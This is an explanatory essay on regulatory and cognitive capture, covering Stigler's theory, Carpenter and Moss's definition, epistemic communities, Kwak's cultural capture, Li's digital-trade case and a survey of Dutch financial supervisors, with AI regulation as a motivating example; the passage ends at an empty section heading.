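# Cognitive capture by expert communities in the regulation of new technologies

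## Regulation, outside experts and the theory of capture

Cognitive capture occurs when government officials, without being bribed or threatened, come to see a problem as an outside group does and drop alternatives they had a duty to weigh. The group may be an industry or a community of experts with nothing to sell. Critics have said that this happened to bank supervisors in the years before the 2008 financial crisis and to nuclear regulators, and they now say it of governments trying to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Some critics say these governments' officials think as the AI companies do, while others say they think as the researchers and advocates do whose main worry is a catastrophe caused by AI.

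The idea of cognitive capture draws on two older bodies of research. Since the 1950s, political scientists, and later economists, have studied how industries shape regulation to serve their own interests, mostly through money and votes. Scholars of international relations have taken a more favorable view of outside influence, studying why governments listen to experts and what governments gain from it. Both are relevant here because regulators seldom know enough on their own.

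### What a regulator needs from outsiders

A regulator is a public body with legal power over an activity, such as selling medicines or running an airline. It writes standards, grants or refuses licences, inspects firms, and penalises those that break the rules. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that an industry may sway the writing of standards more easily than their enforcement at some agencies, and the reverse at others.

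All of this work takes knowledge. For a mature technology, much of that knowledge is in textbooks, and the agency can hire from a large pool of engineers. For a new one, the knowledge is recent and partly unpublished, and the people who have it mostly work for the firms or in the research field around them. AI is an extreme case. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable AI models for 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. The list is hand-curated, not a census, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, which makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims. Stanford HAI also found that about 63% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024 went to industry, 32% to academia and under 5% to government.

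Governments can hire their own specialists, and have done so on a large scale. In *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) cites figures showing that the US federal government's scientific and technical staff grew from about 124,000 in 1954 to 238,000 in 1983. By then scientists, engineers and computer specialists made up 15% of its white-collar workforce, compared with 6% of the workforce outside government. Hiring specialists helps, but it does not make an agency intellectually independent. They bring their training with them, and Haas notes that how far professionals sympathise with their agency's mission depends partly on the field that trained them.

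The political scientist Nolan McCarty (2017) models the problem formally in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*. A legislature decides whether to give an agency power over an industry. The firm holds most of the knowledge of what each policy would do, and the agency can learn about it only by monitoring the firm's efforts to regulate itself, so the agency depends heavily on the industry. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach discusses a related model of McCarty's in which firms collect "expertise rents", gains that come from the complexity of the subject, and a legislature may even prefer an agency that sympathises with the firms.

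Wallach doubts two of that model's assumptions: that enough spending would reveal what a regulation does, and that firms fully understand the social costs of their behaviour. The second looks especially weak for a new technology, because a firm may know its product better than anyone and still have little idea what will happen when millions of people use it. A regulator therefore has reason to consult researchers outside the industry, and so to depend on a second group of outsiders.

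### Stigler's market for regulation

Many economists in the 1960s treated regulation as a remedy for market failures. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for [their] benefit". The article became the standard reference for the theory of regulatory capture, though it never uses that phrase.

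Stigler treated regulation as a product with a demand and a supply. Industries demand it because the state, unlike a firm, can coerce. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Stigler expected a powerful industry to usually prefer barriers against newcomers over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then share it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

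Politicians supply regulation, and they need "votes and resources". A quota on imported oil brings each refiner a great deal of money but costs each consumer only a little, so consumers have little reason to find out about it, let alone campaign against it. Refiners can offer politicians campaign money, fund-raising, jobs for party workers and business for a legislator's law firm. ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise more successfully than consumers do.

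Stigler had limited evidence for his theory. His best test used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to road transport. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail hauls were long (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states, limits varied with all three factors as he expected, and together the factors accounted for about half of the variation. But Carrigan and Coglianese relay a rival explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states tend to have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have chosen the same limits. A second test, on the licensing of occupations, gave results that Stigler called "not robust".

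The words "as a rule" also proved too strong. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telecommunications, removing the very barriers that, according to the theory, industries acquire, and a wave of new environmental and consumer regulation arrived despite industry's opposition. Later versions of the theory are more modest. The economist Sam Peltzman modelled a regulator who seeks political support from every interested group, so that no industry gets everything it wants. In a later essay, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still shelter large firms. Established drug companies, for example, can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can.

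Stigler's explanation of capture does not depend on what regulators believe or on anyone being mistaken. Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal regulator of railways, for favouring the railways. Stigler thought this made as much sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that preaching to the commissioners would change nothing unless the commission's political support and the rewards that commissioners could expect also changed.

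Material capture works through money, jobs, budgets or political pressure. Stigler wrote mostly about legislatures, but agencies can be influenced in the same ways. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, mention campaign contributions, pressure on politicians and the "revolving door", the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. They add that an official who wants to serve the public may back down when an industry threatens political or legal retaliation. Industry can also gain influence through an agency's budget. The US Food and Drug Administration takes user fees from pharmaceutical companies, and Wallach reports that Carpenter is sympathetic to the view that reliance on these fees has let the industry shape the discussion of how to regulate drugs, leading to hurried and lax reviews. In that example, money affects how people talk about the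 problem, so the line between material and cognitive capture is not always sharp.

### A stricter definition

Stigler recommended inferring what a policy's makers intended from who gains by it. Carpenter and Moss think this approach did lasting damage to the field. Almost any regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for winners will find them and can then declare the agency captured. By their definition, regulatory capture occurs when an industry, through its intent and action, repeatedly gets regulation directed away from the public interest and toward its own interests.

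Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, someone who alleges capture must establish three things. The first is an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove it wrong. The second is a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's. The third is that the industry deliberately pursued the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard may cause scholars to miss real cases, but they consider false diagnoses far more common at present. Wallach calls the definition "exceptionally demanding", with reason, because the closest fit Carpenter and Moss could suggest was the Civil Aeronautics Board, and they found the proof incomplete even there.

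In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). The older such a commission grew, Olney wrote, the more it would "take the business and railroad view of things". As Carpenter and Moss observe, the letter proves only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture itself. Olney's prediction concerns what the commissioners would come to think, and Carpenter and Moss see in it an early hint of what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, which is influence through group identity, status and relationships.

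Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose that a well-made safety rule would bring the public a net benefit of 100. If industry influence reduces this to 70, the rule does less good than it should, and the capture is weak. If influence turns the benefit into a loss of 20, the capture is strong, and the public would do better with no rule or with a new policy and a new agency. The distinction depends on the effect on the public, whatever the regulator's motives. An official could serve only the industry and still, by luck, leave the public better off than without regulation. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. The distinction matters for remedies, because abolishing the weakly captured rule would lose the remaining benefit of 70. Capture can also take the form of too little regulation, which they call corrosive capture, and the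 remedy is then more likely to be better rules than no rules.

Carpenter and Moss say that they use "industry" as shorthand, and that labour unions, or activists who value safety or the environment more than the public does, could also capture regulation. But they still require intent. A change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about for private gain. Their definition therefore excludes a regulator who absorbs a mistaken view from sincere experts who aren't working for anyone's profit, however bad the resulting policy.

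### Epistemic communities

Haas, writing about international agreements, supplied the best-known account of such experts. An epistemic community, as Haas defines it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs, about what produces the problem and which policies would lead to which results;
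- standards of validity, by which they judge what counts as knowledge in their field;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a common effort on a set of problems, presumably from the conviction that human welfare will gain.

A group must have all four features to count as an epistemic community. Economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but not a cause, but Keynesian economists who contribute systematically to particular projects could form an epistemic community. In the international management of whaling, Haas counts the whale biologists as one, and distinguishes them from the industry's managers and the environmental lobby. According to Haas, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if serious anomalies challenged their causal beliefs, while an interest group would carry on. He presents this more as part of the concept than as a finding, and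 withdrawing would be hard for people with reputations at stake.

Officials turn to such groups under uncertainty, when they lack adequate information about the situation or the general knowledge to predict what different actions would do. They may be able to list the possible outcomes but not attach probabilities to them. Often they notice this only when a crisis occurs. Experts can then explain causes and effects, trace how one problem connects with another, help draft the policy, and even help a government work out what its own interests are. Haas stresses that they provide an interpretation rather than raw data or guesswork. Some officials consult experts to get backing for a decision they have already made, or to have someone share the blame if it goes wrong. Even then, the experts may move policy toward their own goals.

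Haas was hopeful that expert communities could help governments learn new patterns of reasoning and cooperate where a contest of power would have kept them apart, as in the protection of the ozone layer. He knew the objections that handing decisions to specialists reduces the public's access to power, that favouring one discipline shuts out insights from others, and that experts carry unexamined assumptions from their society and the institutions that fund them. He replied that all technical advice reflects some social conditioning, but that this conditioning varies and is not permanent. Atmospheric scientists employed by industry, for example, had stood by their findings on ozone against their company's immediate economic needs. Haas argued that informed study can detect or reduce the distortions over time. His approach concerns only how much influence experts have, and he did not claim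 that a community's consensus is true.

Expert advice can narrow a regulator's view as well as inform it. Experts help overloaded officials partly by ruling options out, and Haas acknowledges that this can limit the alternatives considered. They may reject an option because it would fail, because it does not fit their community's values, or because their methods cannot measure what it would achieve. Officials who consulted them for lack of knowledge will struggle to tell which reason applied. Haas expected experts to have more influence when officials without strong views of their own regulate an issue for the first time, and he expected the patterns set then to persist in later decisions. New technologies often present these conditions. The correction that Haas relied on takes years, and by then an agency may have written its rules, hired its staff and chosen which data to collect based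 on the first experts' view.

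## What cognitive capture means

Cognitive capture occurs when an agency's officials can no longer judge outside advice because they have come to see the problem as their advisers do. Following outside advice is not enough to show capture, since the advice may be good. The economist Willem Buiter gave the idea its best-known wording at the Kansas City Federal Reserve's 2008 conference, where he accused the US Federal Reserve of "cognitive regulatory capture" by Wall Street. In his account, quoted in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), the people in charge of an agency end up "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they supervise.

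Buiter contrasted this with bribery and blackmail. He complained that the Federal Reserve listened to Wall Street and believed what it heard, and so treated the financial sector's comfort as a goal in itself, whether or not this served its legal mandate of employment and price stability. He restated the idea more plainly in the Atlanta Fed's *An interview with Willem Buiter, chief economist, Citigroup* (2013), saying that through social and working contact, the regulator absorbs the industry's views, fears and sense of what can be done, and loses some or all of "the capacity for independent judgment". The later version is more useful because it identifies the harm as the loss of judgment rather than agreement with the industry, since an official can agree with a bank and still be able to refuse it later.

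### Buiter's osmosis and Kwak's culture

Kwak calls influence through group identity, status and relationships "cultural" because it works through shared but unstated understandings about the world. He calls it "capture" because, like traditional capture, it can lead to regulation that serves an industry's ends.

Buiter describes a condition in which officials have already taken on the industry's objectives and neglect their mandate, so capture in his sense is always a failure. Kwak describes a channel of influence through which the industry shapes officials' idea of the public interest, though they still mean to serve it. This influence may lead them to harm the public, or it may only sway their choice between two policies when neither is clearly better. Kwak therefore says that cultural capture is not necessarily capture in the strict sense of Carpenter and Moss.

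Buiter and Kwak also differ on intent. The osmosis Buiter describes happens without anyone trying, whereas Kwak expects sophisticated interest groups to cultivate this influence deliberately. Kwak also thinks it lasts longer than influence through money. An official who sides with an industry for gain would switch sides for a better offer, but one who holds a view partly because it carries prestige will struggle to identify why she holds it, and neither money nor argument will easily change her mind.

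Both writers describe officials who adopt an outside group's view of a problem. Policy scholars call such a view a frame. It defines what counts as the problem, which facts are relevant and which remedies deserve consideration. Sharing a frame becomes cognitive capture only when it keeps officials from considering alternatives they had a duty to weigh.

Kwak cites a different use of the phrase by Adair Turner, who chaired Britain's Financial Services Authority. Turner used "cognitive capture" for the regulator's habit of solving problems together with a bank when it should have been enforcing its rules. An official could work this way and still think independently. Cognitive and material capture can also occur together. In an article that Naked Capitalism (2009) reproduces, Buiter wrote that he "used to believe" the banks' capture of governments was cognitive and not financial, but he now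 believed this only of "many, perhaps even most" of the officials involved.

### Deep capture and the third face of power

Hanson and Yosifon (2003), in *The Situation*, call the kind of influence that Stigler studied "shallow capture". One of Stigler's examples was the federal programme for about 70,000 American beekeepers, each of whom gains hundreds of times as much from it as any one taxpayer loses. Hanson and Yosifon think economists stopped too soon, because groups that compete for power over regulators should also compete for power over what people believe, including what people regard as common sense. Hanson and Yosifon call this "deep capture", and it extends beyond government to universities, the press and the public.

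Hanson and Yosifon's historical example is the dispute over Galileo. In early seventeenth-century Italy, scripture, the authorities and ordinary eyesight all supported the belief that the Sun moves around the Earth. The Church was powerful enough to shape what people counted as knowledge, so the belief looked like plain fact rather than one party's position. The case is not a pure example of capture without pressure, because the Inquisition made Galileo kneel and renounce his views. Hanson and Yosifon then discuss economists who study law, who explain everyone else's conduct by self-interest but describe their own success as the victory of better ideas.

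Hanson and Yosifon trace this to the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances. An official who makes this error about herself will conclude that because she is honest, nobody has influenced her. She is sincere, but that is poor evidence that she is independent. However, deep capture is too broad a concept for examining a particular agency. If a whole society shares a frame, a researcher has little to compare the agency with and cannot say that one group's frame displaced another's.

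*Regulatory capture's third face of power*, by the sociologist Wendy Li (2023), takes its title from an older distinction in the study of power. Li explains the distinction with an analogy from sport, as the journalist David Dayen (2023) reports. One can look for power in who wins the game, in the referee, or in the field, the rules and the "agreement that there is even a game at all". Capture of the third kind appears as consensus. Industry lobbyists take ideas that a circle of officials already accepts and apply them to a new subject, and the officials then build the extended ideas into research and law.

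Li studied "digital trade", the treatment of data and online services in US trade agreements. She worked in the office of the US trade representative from 2015 to 2017. For the study she interviewed 33 trade professionals, did six months of fieldwork in Washington and obtained emails between officials and lobbyists under freedom of information law. According to a passage of her article reproduced in Slackfeed's *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (2024), officials at the start of the Obama administration had no digital trade agenda and were even pursuing policies that contradicted the later one. The trade office listened to film studios, music labels and software firms, which wanted online platforms to be held responsible for copyrighted material that users posted.

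The technology companies tried to change this. Their lobbyists argued that data crossing a border was like any other good or service, so restricting it was a trade barrier. As Dayen recounts, officials who accepted the comparison moved the subject from the intellectual property negotiators to the services office, which normally aimed for free flow. Much of the lobbying took place over lunch or coffee, in conversations one lobbyist described as half about work and half about children. Late in the Obama years, the office set up a working group on digital trade, which began with a meeting at the US Chamber of Commerce. The group asked the International Trade Commission, the government's research body on trade, to expand its work on the subject. Much of the commission's data came from the companies. The commission raised its estimate of how much digital trade would add to growth, and industry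 groups presented the new figure to the negotiators.

The lobbyists in Li's case acted deliberately, so it is closer to Carpenter and Moss's definition than Buiter's osmosis is. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research from Wendy Li Featured in New York Times Op-Ed* (2023) mentions redacted emails in which Trump-era negotiators exchanged suggestions with lobbyists for Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon for the text of the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

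The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom objects in *Corralling Capture* that capture without material incentives begins to resemble "the marketplace of ideas", in which some ideas win and others do not. Almost any policy can also seem to be in the public interest. Perhaps the technology lobbyists simply had better arguments than the film studios. The concept of cognitive capture is worth keeping only if it can be distinguished from ordinary ways of forming an opinion.

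### Four things that resemble cognitive capture

Suppose that a law requires a safety agency to reduce deaths from fires in home battery packs, a new product. The manufacturers attribute every fire to a defective cell and favour factory testing. Another possible remedy is to restrict where people may install the packs, for instance by keeping them away from bedrooms and stairs. After two years of meetings with the manufacturers, the officials file each fire under "cell defect", collect data only on cells and never compare the two remedies. Nobody has offered them anything or threatened them. This is cognitive capture, but it would no longer be if small details of the example were different.

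In one variation, the manufacturers give the agency their fire records, and the agency's own laboratory repeats the tests. The officials compare factory testing with installation limits and conclude that testing would save more lives. They now agree with the industry completely, but no capture has occurred, because good evidence persuaded them and contrary evidence could have changed their minds. Kwak regards argument and evidence as the uncontroversial part of lobbying, and he accepts that bank regulators before 2008 may have been sincerely convinced that free financial markets were good for the public. In practice, he expects nonrational influences mostly to encourage beliefs that plausible arguments also support, so the influences and the arguments may both contribute to a single decision.

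An official may also bring the view with her. The agency's new head might have always believed that people should put what they like in their own homes. The president might have appointed her for this reason, and she might reject installation limits before meeting a single manufacturer. *Incentives and Ideology* (Kwak, 2014) describes something similar in US finance. Alan Greenspan at the Federal Reserve and Larry Summers and Tim Geithner at the Treasury all believed that lightly regulated financial markets were good for the economy, and the presidents who appointed them endorsed that belief. Voters can put an ideology in charge and later remove it. But an official's long-held belief does not necessarily rule out outside influence. Kwak adds that the financial industry uses sponsored research and publicity to turn ideas, often sincere ones, into political weapons. If an outside group helped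 decide who got the job, its influence began before the official took office.

Groupthink, by contrast, is the tendency of a close-knit group to stop voicing doubts for the sake of agreement, and it can occur without outside influence. The agency's engineers might have spent twenty years together investigating faulty wiring, and so expect every fire to begin with a faulty part. A junior colleague suggests installation limits, gets no response and does not suggest them again. The manufacturers may even dislike the outcome, since factory tests cost them money. Groupthink could harm the public as much as capture would, but keeping manufacturers out of the agency would not help, whereas protecting the junior colleague might. The two can also combine if the engineers first learned their view from the industry and have since maintained it among themselves.

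Justified deference is the hardest of the four to separate from capture, because no agency can check everything. Suppose officials ask a panel of chemists at what temperature a cell catches fire, and use the answer without repeating the measurements. This is sensible because the question is within the chemists' field, other chemists could expose a wrong answer, and the agency still chooses the remedy. But if the chemists then dismiss installation limits because they have no method for modelling them, and the agency drops the idea, the officials have deferred on a question that training in chemistry does not settle.

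Kwak illustrates the difficulty with regulators who were considering whether to let banks use statistical models to work out how much capital they needed. Some of them could not follow the mathematics, yet they had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was wrong and a new theory that was largely untried but had famous economists behind it. Kwak grants that academic endorsement may be a valid sign that a theory is correct. Deferring to the economists was defensible at that point, provided that someone kept checking how the models performed.

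### Whether the shared view must be false

One can make a fair case for reserving the term for false beliefs. If the manufacturers are right about the cells, the public has lost nothing by officials agreeing with them, and it seems perverse to accuse people of capture for being right. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires a shift away from the public interest, which a correct view would seldom cause. Kwak himself asks why regulators accept theories that are "wrong or at least widely contested."

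The truth about a new technology may take decades to emerge, and a bad result does not prove that the decision was bad. Kwak notes that a football team may be right to gamble on gaining the last yard even if it fails. He says that even the financial crisis could in theory have been a fluke, though he is highly sceptical of this. An agency that has lost its judgment may also be right by luck.

Hanson and Yosifon's account of Galileo illustrates the same difficulty, though they use it to make a different point. The old astronomy worked well enough for most purposes at the time, and Galileo's argument from the tides, on which he relied heavily, was wrong. A contemporary would have struggled to work out which side was correct, but would have found it much easier to see that the authorities had forbidden one side to make its case.

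Within limits, it is therefore enough that officials never tested the view. An agency does not fail in its duty by skipping a comparison that nobody had proposed or that would have taken ten years. Kwak's phrase "widely contested" suggests a reasonable threshold. If informed people disputed the view at the time, officials had notice that it needed examining, and their failure to examine it shows that they stopped judging for themselves. A charge of capture must also establish that the public lost something as a result.

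### Communities with no commercial stake

Carpenter and Moss allow for capture by unions and activists as well as by firms. There are good reasons to hesitate before extending the idea to experts with nothing to sell. A firm wants lower costs or weaker competitors, so an investigator has some idea which way it would push a regulator. Scientists who want fewer people to die in fires have no such obvious bias, and they may want exactly what the law wants. If sincere advocates can capture an agency, every successful campaign for clean air starts to look like capture, and the word loses much of its meaning. An agency with a duty to protect the environment will agree with environmentalists on many issues. Critics have accused the US Environmental Protection Agency of capture by environmental groups, but Kwak notes that the legal scholars Nicholas Bagley and Richard Revesz have rebutted the charge.

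On the other hand, the psychology does not depend on profit. Officials can admire scientists, identify with them and befriend them as easily as they can bankers. In discussing the public interest, Carpenter and Moss cite James Madison, who defined a faction as citizens moved by "some common impulse of passion, or of interest" against the good of the community, so passion alone could be the motive. Expert communities also have things to gain, such as research funds, official posts and the adoption of a policy to which their members have devoted their careers. Officials may also be less guarded with people who are plainly not selling anything.

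The case for including such communities is stronger, because the official has lost independent judgment whoever the advisers were. But the charge then differs from Carpenter and Moss's, because it does not depend on intent and so does not accuse the experts of bad faith. If the law tells the battery agency to prevent deaths, its officials are supposed to agree with people who want to prevent deaths, so that agreement is not a sign of capture. Suspicion should arise when officials neglect something else the law requires, such as considering the cost to households or the danger from whatever people would use instead of batteries.

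### A four-part test

The literature on capture has no agreed test for the cognitive kind. The following is a working test built from the ideas of these writers, and anyone who finds a better one should use it. To show cognitive capture, a critic must establish all four points:

1. A traceable frame: the officials' view of the problem came from the group.
2. A route into the agency: there is a known way by which the view reached them, such as regular meetings, recruitment or commissioned research.
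3. Untested alternatives: other views or remedies were available at the time, and officials with a duty to weigh them set them aside without examination.
4. Decisions tilted against the mandate: as a result, the agency decided in ways that served its legal purpose less well.

Tracing the frame and its route to officials distinguishes capture from groupthink, and from an ideology that officials held before the group influenced them. Requiring that alternatives went untested excludes honest persuasion and justified deference. The test refers to the agency's mandate because of Buiter's complaint about the Federal Reserve and because Carpenter and Moss insist on a shift away from the public interest. Without the mandate condition, every agency with a narrow outlook would count as captured, even if that outlook did no harm. If payment or pressure alone explains the decisions, the case is one of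 material capture.

Li's study of digital trade shows how the test works and where it becomes difficult to apply. The frame can be traced back to at least 2012, when the Internet Association, a lobbying group led by Amazon, Facebook and Google, was presenting the freedom to innovate as essential to the internet and to prosperity. According to Dayen, the trade official Jonathan McHale was still ambivalent about data at a public event in 2013, while the lobbyists on the panel insisted that officials should treat any barrier to data like a tariff. McHale later came to share the lobbyists' view. Li found many emails and public remarks in which officials repeated the lobbyists' talking points. The route by which the frame reached officials, from the lunches to the working group, is equally clear.

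The evidence on alternatives is good but less complete. Officials knew of at least one rival view, that of the copyright holders, and had once acted on it. The research that might have tested the new view relied heavily on the companies' own figures. Fuller evidence would include how the negotiators handled any objections they heard about privacy or competition.

People still dispute whether the decisions went against the mandate. Critics say the rules could stop governments from inspecting algorithms for breaches of labour or competition law. When Dayen's magazine put the criticism to Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, he replied that the administration's digital standards were "aligned with the basic values of the administration". Christine Bliss, who heads an association of service companies, denied that the rules would hamper new laws on technology firms. AEI, a free-market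 think tank, points to exceptions in the agreement with Mexico and Canada, and to other countries that have similar provisions and still regulate at home. A trade office is also partly meant to open foreign markets to American firms, so friendliness to exporters does not by itself go against its mandate.

The frame has also been less fixed than Li's word "institutionalized" might suggest. AEI reports, with disapproval, that Katherine Tai, President Biden's trade representative, came to argue that domestic laws on privacy, competition and consumer protection should come before any further opening of digital trade. Money may also have played some part. McHale later became a vice president of a technology trade association, and Bliss had been a career official in the trade office before she joined hers.

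## How regulators come to share an expert community's view

Li traced the technology companies' idea from lunches to a working group to a trade agreement, but that route does not explain why a lunch should change an official's mind. According to Kwak, officials more readily adopt a position when it comes from people they regard as part of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status), or people they know and expect to meet again (relationships). None of these should influence an official who cares only about her material interests, or one who forms her views purely on the evidence.

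Kwak gives the example of an agency employee who meets a lawyer for an investment bank. They went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children attend the same school. These three influences act together here, but each can also act alone. A civil servant who thinks of bankers as the other side may still find it awkward to rule against someone she keeps meeting at school events.

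### Arbitrary groups and false stars

Much of the evidence for these influences comes from experiments in psychology and economics. Researchers often sort strangers into groups at random or by some trivial attribute, then have them play games for money. In one study that Kwak cites, participants gave more money to members of their own group, and were quicker to reward them and slower to punish them. In another, participants trusted their own group more and were more trustworthy toward it. Trainee officers in the Swiss military showed the same pattern outside the laboratory, trusting members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. The officers had been assigned to platoons at random, so their trust could not have come from existing similarities.

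To test the effect of status, experimenters gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars", supposedly for their scores but effectively at random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Stars received better offers. The other players may have thought that people who are good at trivia deserve more, or are more likely to turn down a low offer, but Kwak argues that even then, status earned in one activity would be affecting behaviour in an unrelated one. In other experiments, high-status players did better even when everyone could see that their status was random. Kwak also cites research suggesting that people rely on status most when it is hard to learn about a subject for themselves. Officials dealing with a new technology are often in that position.

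Some of the evidence on relationships comes from a study of supermarket cashiers, in which a cashier's productivity depended on that of the colleagues directly behind her, who could watch her work, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. People seem to care most about the opinion of those who can see what they do and whom they will meet again.

These results carry over to agencies only in part. They show that people favour their own group and defer to status even when they gain nothing by it and the group or status is meaningless, but not how strong the effect would be in a regulator's office. It could be weaker there because an official has to give written reasons, which her colleagues and lawyers read and a court may review. But she may also have known the industry's people for twenty years, which could strengthen it. A larger gap is that the experiments mostly measured generosity, trust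 and imitation, whereas cognitive capture requires an official to adopt a whole view of a problem. Kwak concedes that experiments on real regulatory decisions are unlikely to be practical, and that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that such influences decided the outcome.

These influences favour whichever outsiders the officials resemble, admire and meet, who need not be from industry. In early 2011 the chair of the US derivatives regulator estimated that large institutions and corporations accounted for more than 90% of the 475 meetings his agency had held on its new rules in five months. But someone who joins an environmental agency probably already thinks of herself as a protector of the environment.

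Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up the new US consumer finance bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, naming the bank regulator they worked for. Regulators often station employees inside large banks, and this employee had evidently come to see the visitors from Washington as the outsiders.

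### A survey of Dutch supervisors

The most direct test of identity among working regulators comes from the Netherlands, where about half of financial supervisors have previously worked in the industry. For *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, Veltrop and de Haan (2014) sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone responsible for financial supervision at the country's central bank and its market-conduct authority, and analysed 254 responses. Supervisors used a seven-point scale to rate statements such as whether criticism of the financial sector feels like a personal insult and whether they usually say "we" rather than "they" when talking about it. They also reported how many years they had worked in the sector before becoming supervisors, which averaged 4.9.

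On average, the supervisors did not identify strongly with the sector, scoring 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for identification with their own profession. But those with longer industry careers identified with it more (β = .18). An extra six years or so in the industry (one standard deviation) went with a score just under a fifth of a point higher. This attachment did not fade with time at the agency. Veltrop and de Haan write that time there made no difference, but their regression shows a small positive link (β = .14), so longer-serving supervisors identified with the industry slightly more, if anything. That would fit Buiter's idea of osmosis, but it could also be because supervisors who dislike the sector tend to leave.

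Identification with the sector was associated with poorer performance at work (β = −.17). Multiplying this coefficient by the one linking industry experience to identification gives an indirect effect of experience on performance of about −.03, with a 95% interval of −.07 to −.02 (a table in the same paper gives −.07 to −.01). Both intervals exclude zero, but the effect is very small and depends on which other variables are held constant. The simple correlation between sector identification and performance was only −.05. Supervisors who felt attached to the sector also tended to feel attached to their profession, and attachment to the profession was associated with better performance. The harm becomes clear when Veltrop and de Haan compare supervisors who are equally attached to their profession.

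A strong professional identity removed the harm. The indirect effect was −.07 among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession, but −.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among those who identified strongly. It seems that a supervisor can feel at home in the industry and still do her job as long as she also thinks of herself as a supervisor, so professional identity is a possible remedy.

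The measure of performance is the weakest part of the study. Confidentiality prevented Veltrop and de Haan from linking the answers to anyone else's assessment, so they asked supervisors to rate themselves as they thought their boss would. The average rating was 6.1 out of 7, and the ratings correlated only weakly (r = .17) with the formal yearly evaluations that respondents reported. Supervisors rated themselves on statements about matters like completing assigned duties adequately, and none of the published examples concerns leniency toward banks. A supervisor who had completely absorbed the industry's view could still have given herself the top rating, especially if her boss had absorbed it too. The survey is decent evidence that an industry career leaves a lasting attachment, but much weaker evidence that the attachment changes what supervisors decide.

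### Too much information and too little

An official can resist every social influence and still end up working from one party's account of the problem, because she depends on others for information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how too much information can cause this. US law obliges an agency to "consider" everything outsiders submit on a proposed rule, and sets almost no limits on how much they may send. A well-funded party can therefore supply a stream of letters, meetings, memos, technical comments and petitions, all of which staff must work through. Groups that cannot afford to keep up drop out, leaving nobody to tell the agency which submissions it could safely ignore.

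Wagner calls this information capture, meaning that a party gains control over a rule through the quantity of information and the burden of processing it. The party can succeed by wearing the others down, without persuading anyone. This can happen to officials who are determined to resist, and even when nobody is trying to manipulate them, because a thorough party with a large staff produces just as much information. Information capture differs from cognitive capture because an exhausted official may not believe any of what she has read. But if she has spent three years answering one party's list of issues, she has probably had little time to think of others.

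For a new technology, the problem is more often that too little information exists outside the firms, as in McCarty's model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*. Kwak notes another of McCarty's results, that how much useful information an agency can get from a firm's behaviour may depend on how closely their preferences match. A firm that expects sympathetic treatment has less reason to disguise what it knows, so an agency may have to choose between learning more and keeping its distance from the firm.

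*Complexity, capacity, and capture* (McCarty, 2013) describes three positions on financial reform after the 2008 crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks, their opponents wanted little intervention beyond ending bailouts, and a middle group wanted to leave the industry's structure alone and give regulators more capacity and power. The middle group largely prevailed. But an agency that wants more capacity in a complex field needs knowledge, and if the firms hold most of it, a larger budget may lead to more contact with them.

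Reiss (2014) draws a more favourable conclusion from the same facts. Industry has information that nobody else has and shares it more willingly with a friendly regulator, so calling a close relationship "capture" condemns it before anyone has weighed its benefits. *Beyond regulatory capture* similarly argues that the knowledge needed to regulate oil production, civil aviation and nuclear power often exists only inside those industries, and that talk of capture has limited scholars' understanding of what expertise does in regulation. These are good arguments against treating closeness as proof of capture, but closeness can still do harm, because an official who can get a fact only from the firm cannot easily check it.

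### How academic experts form their views

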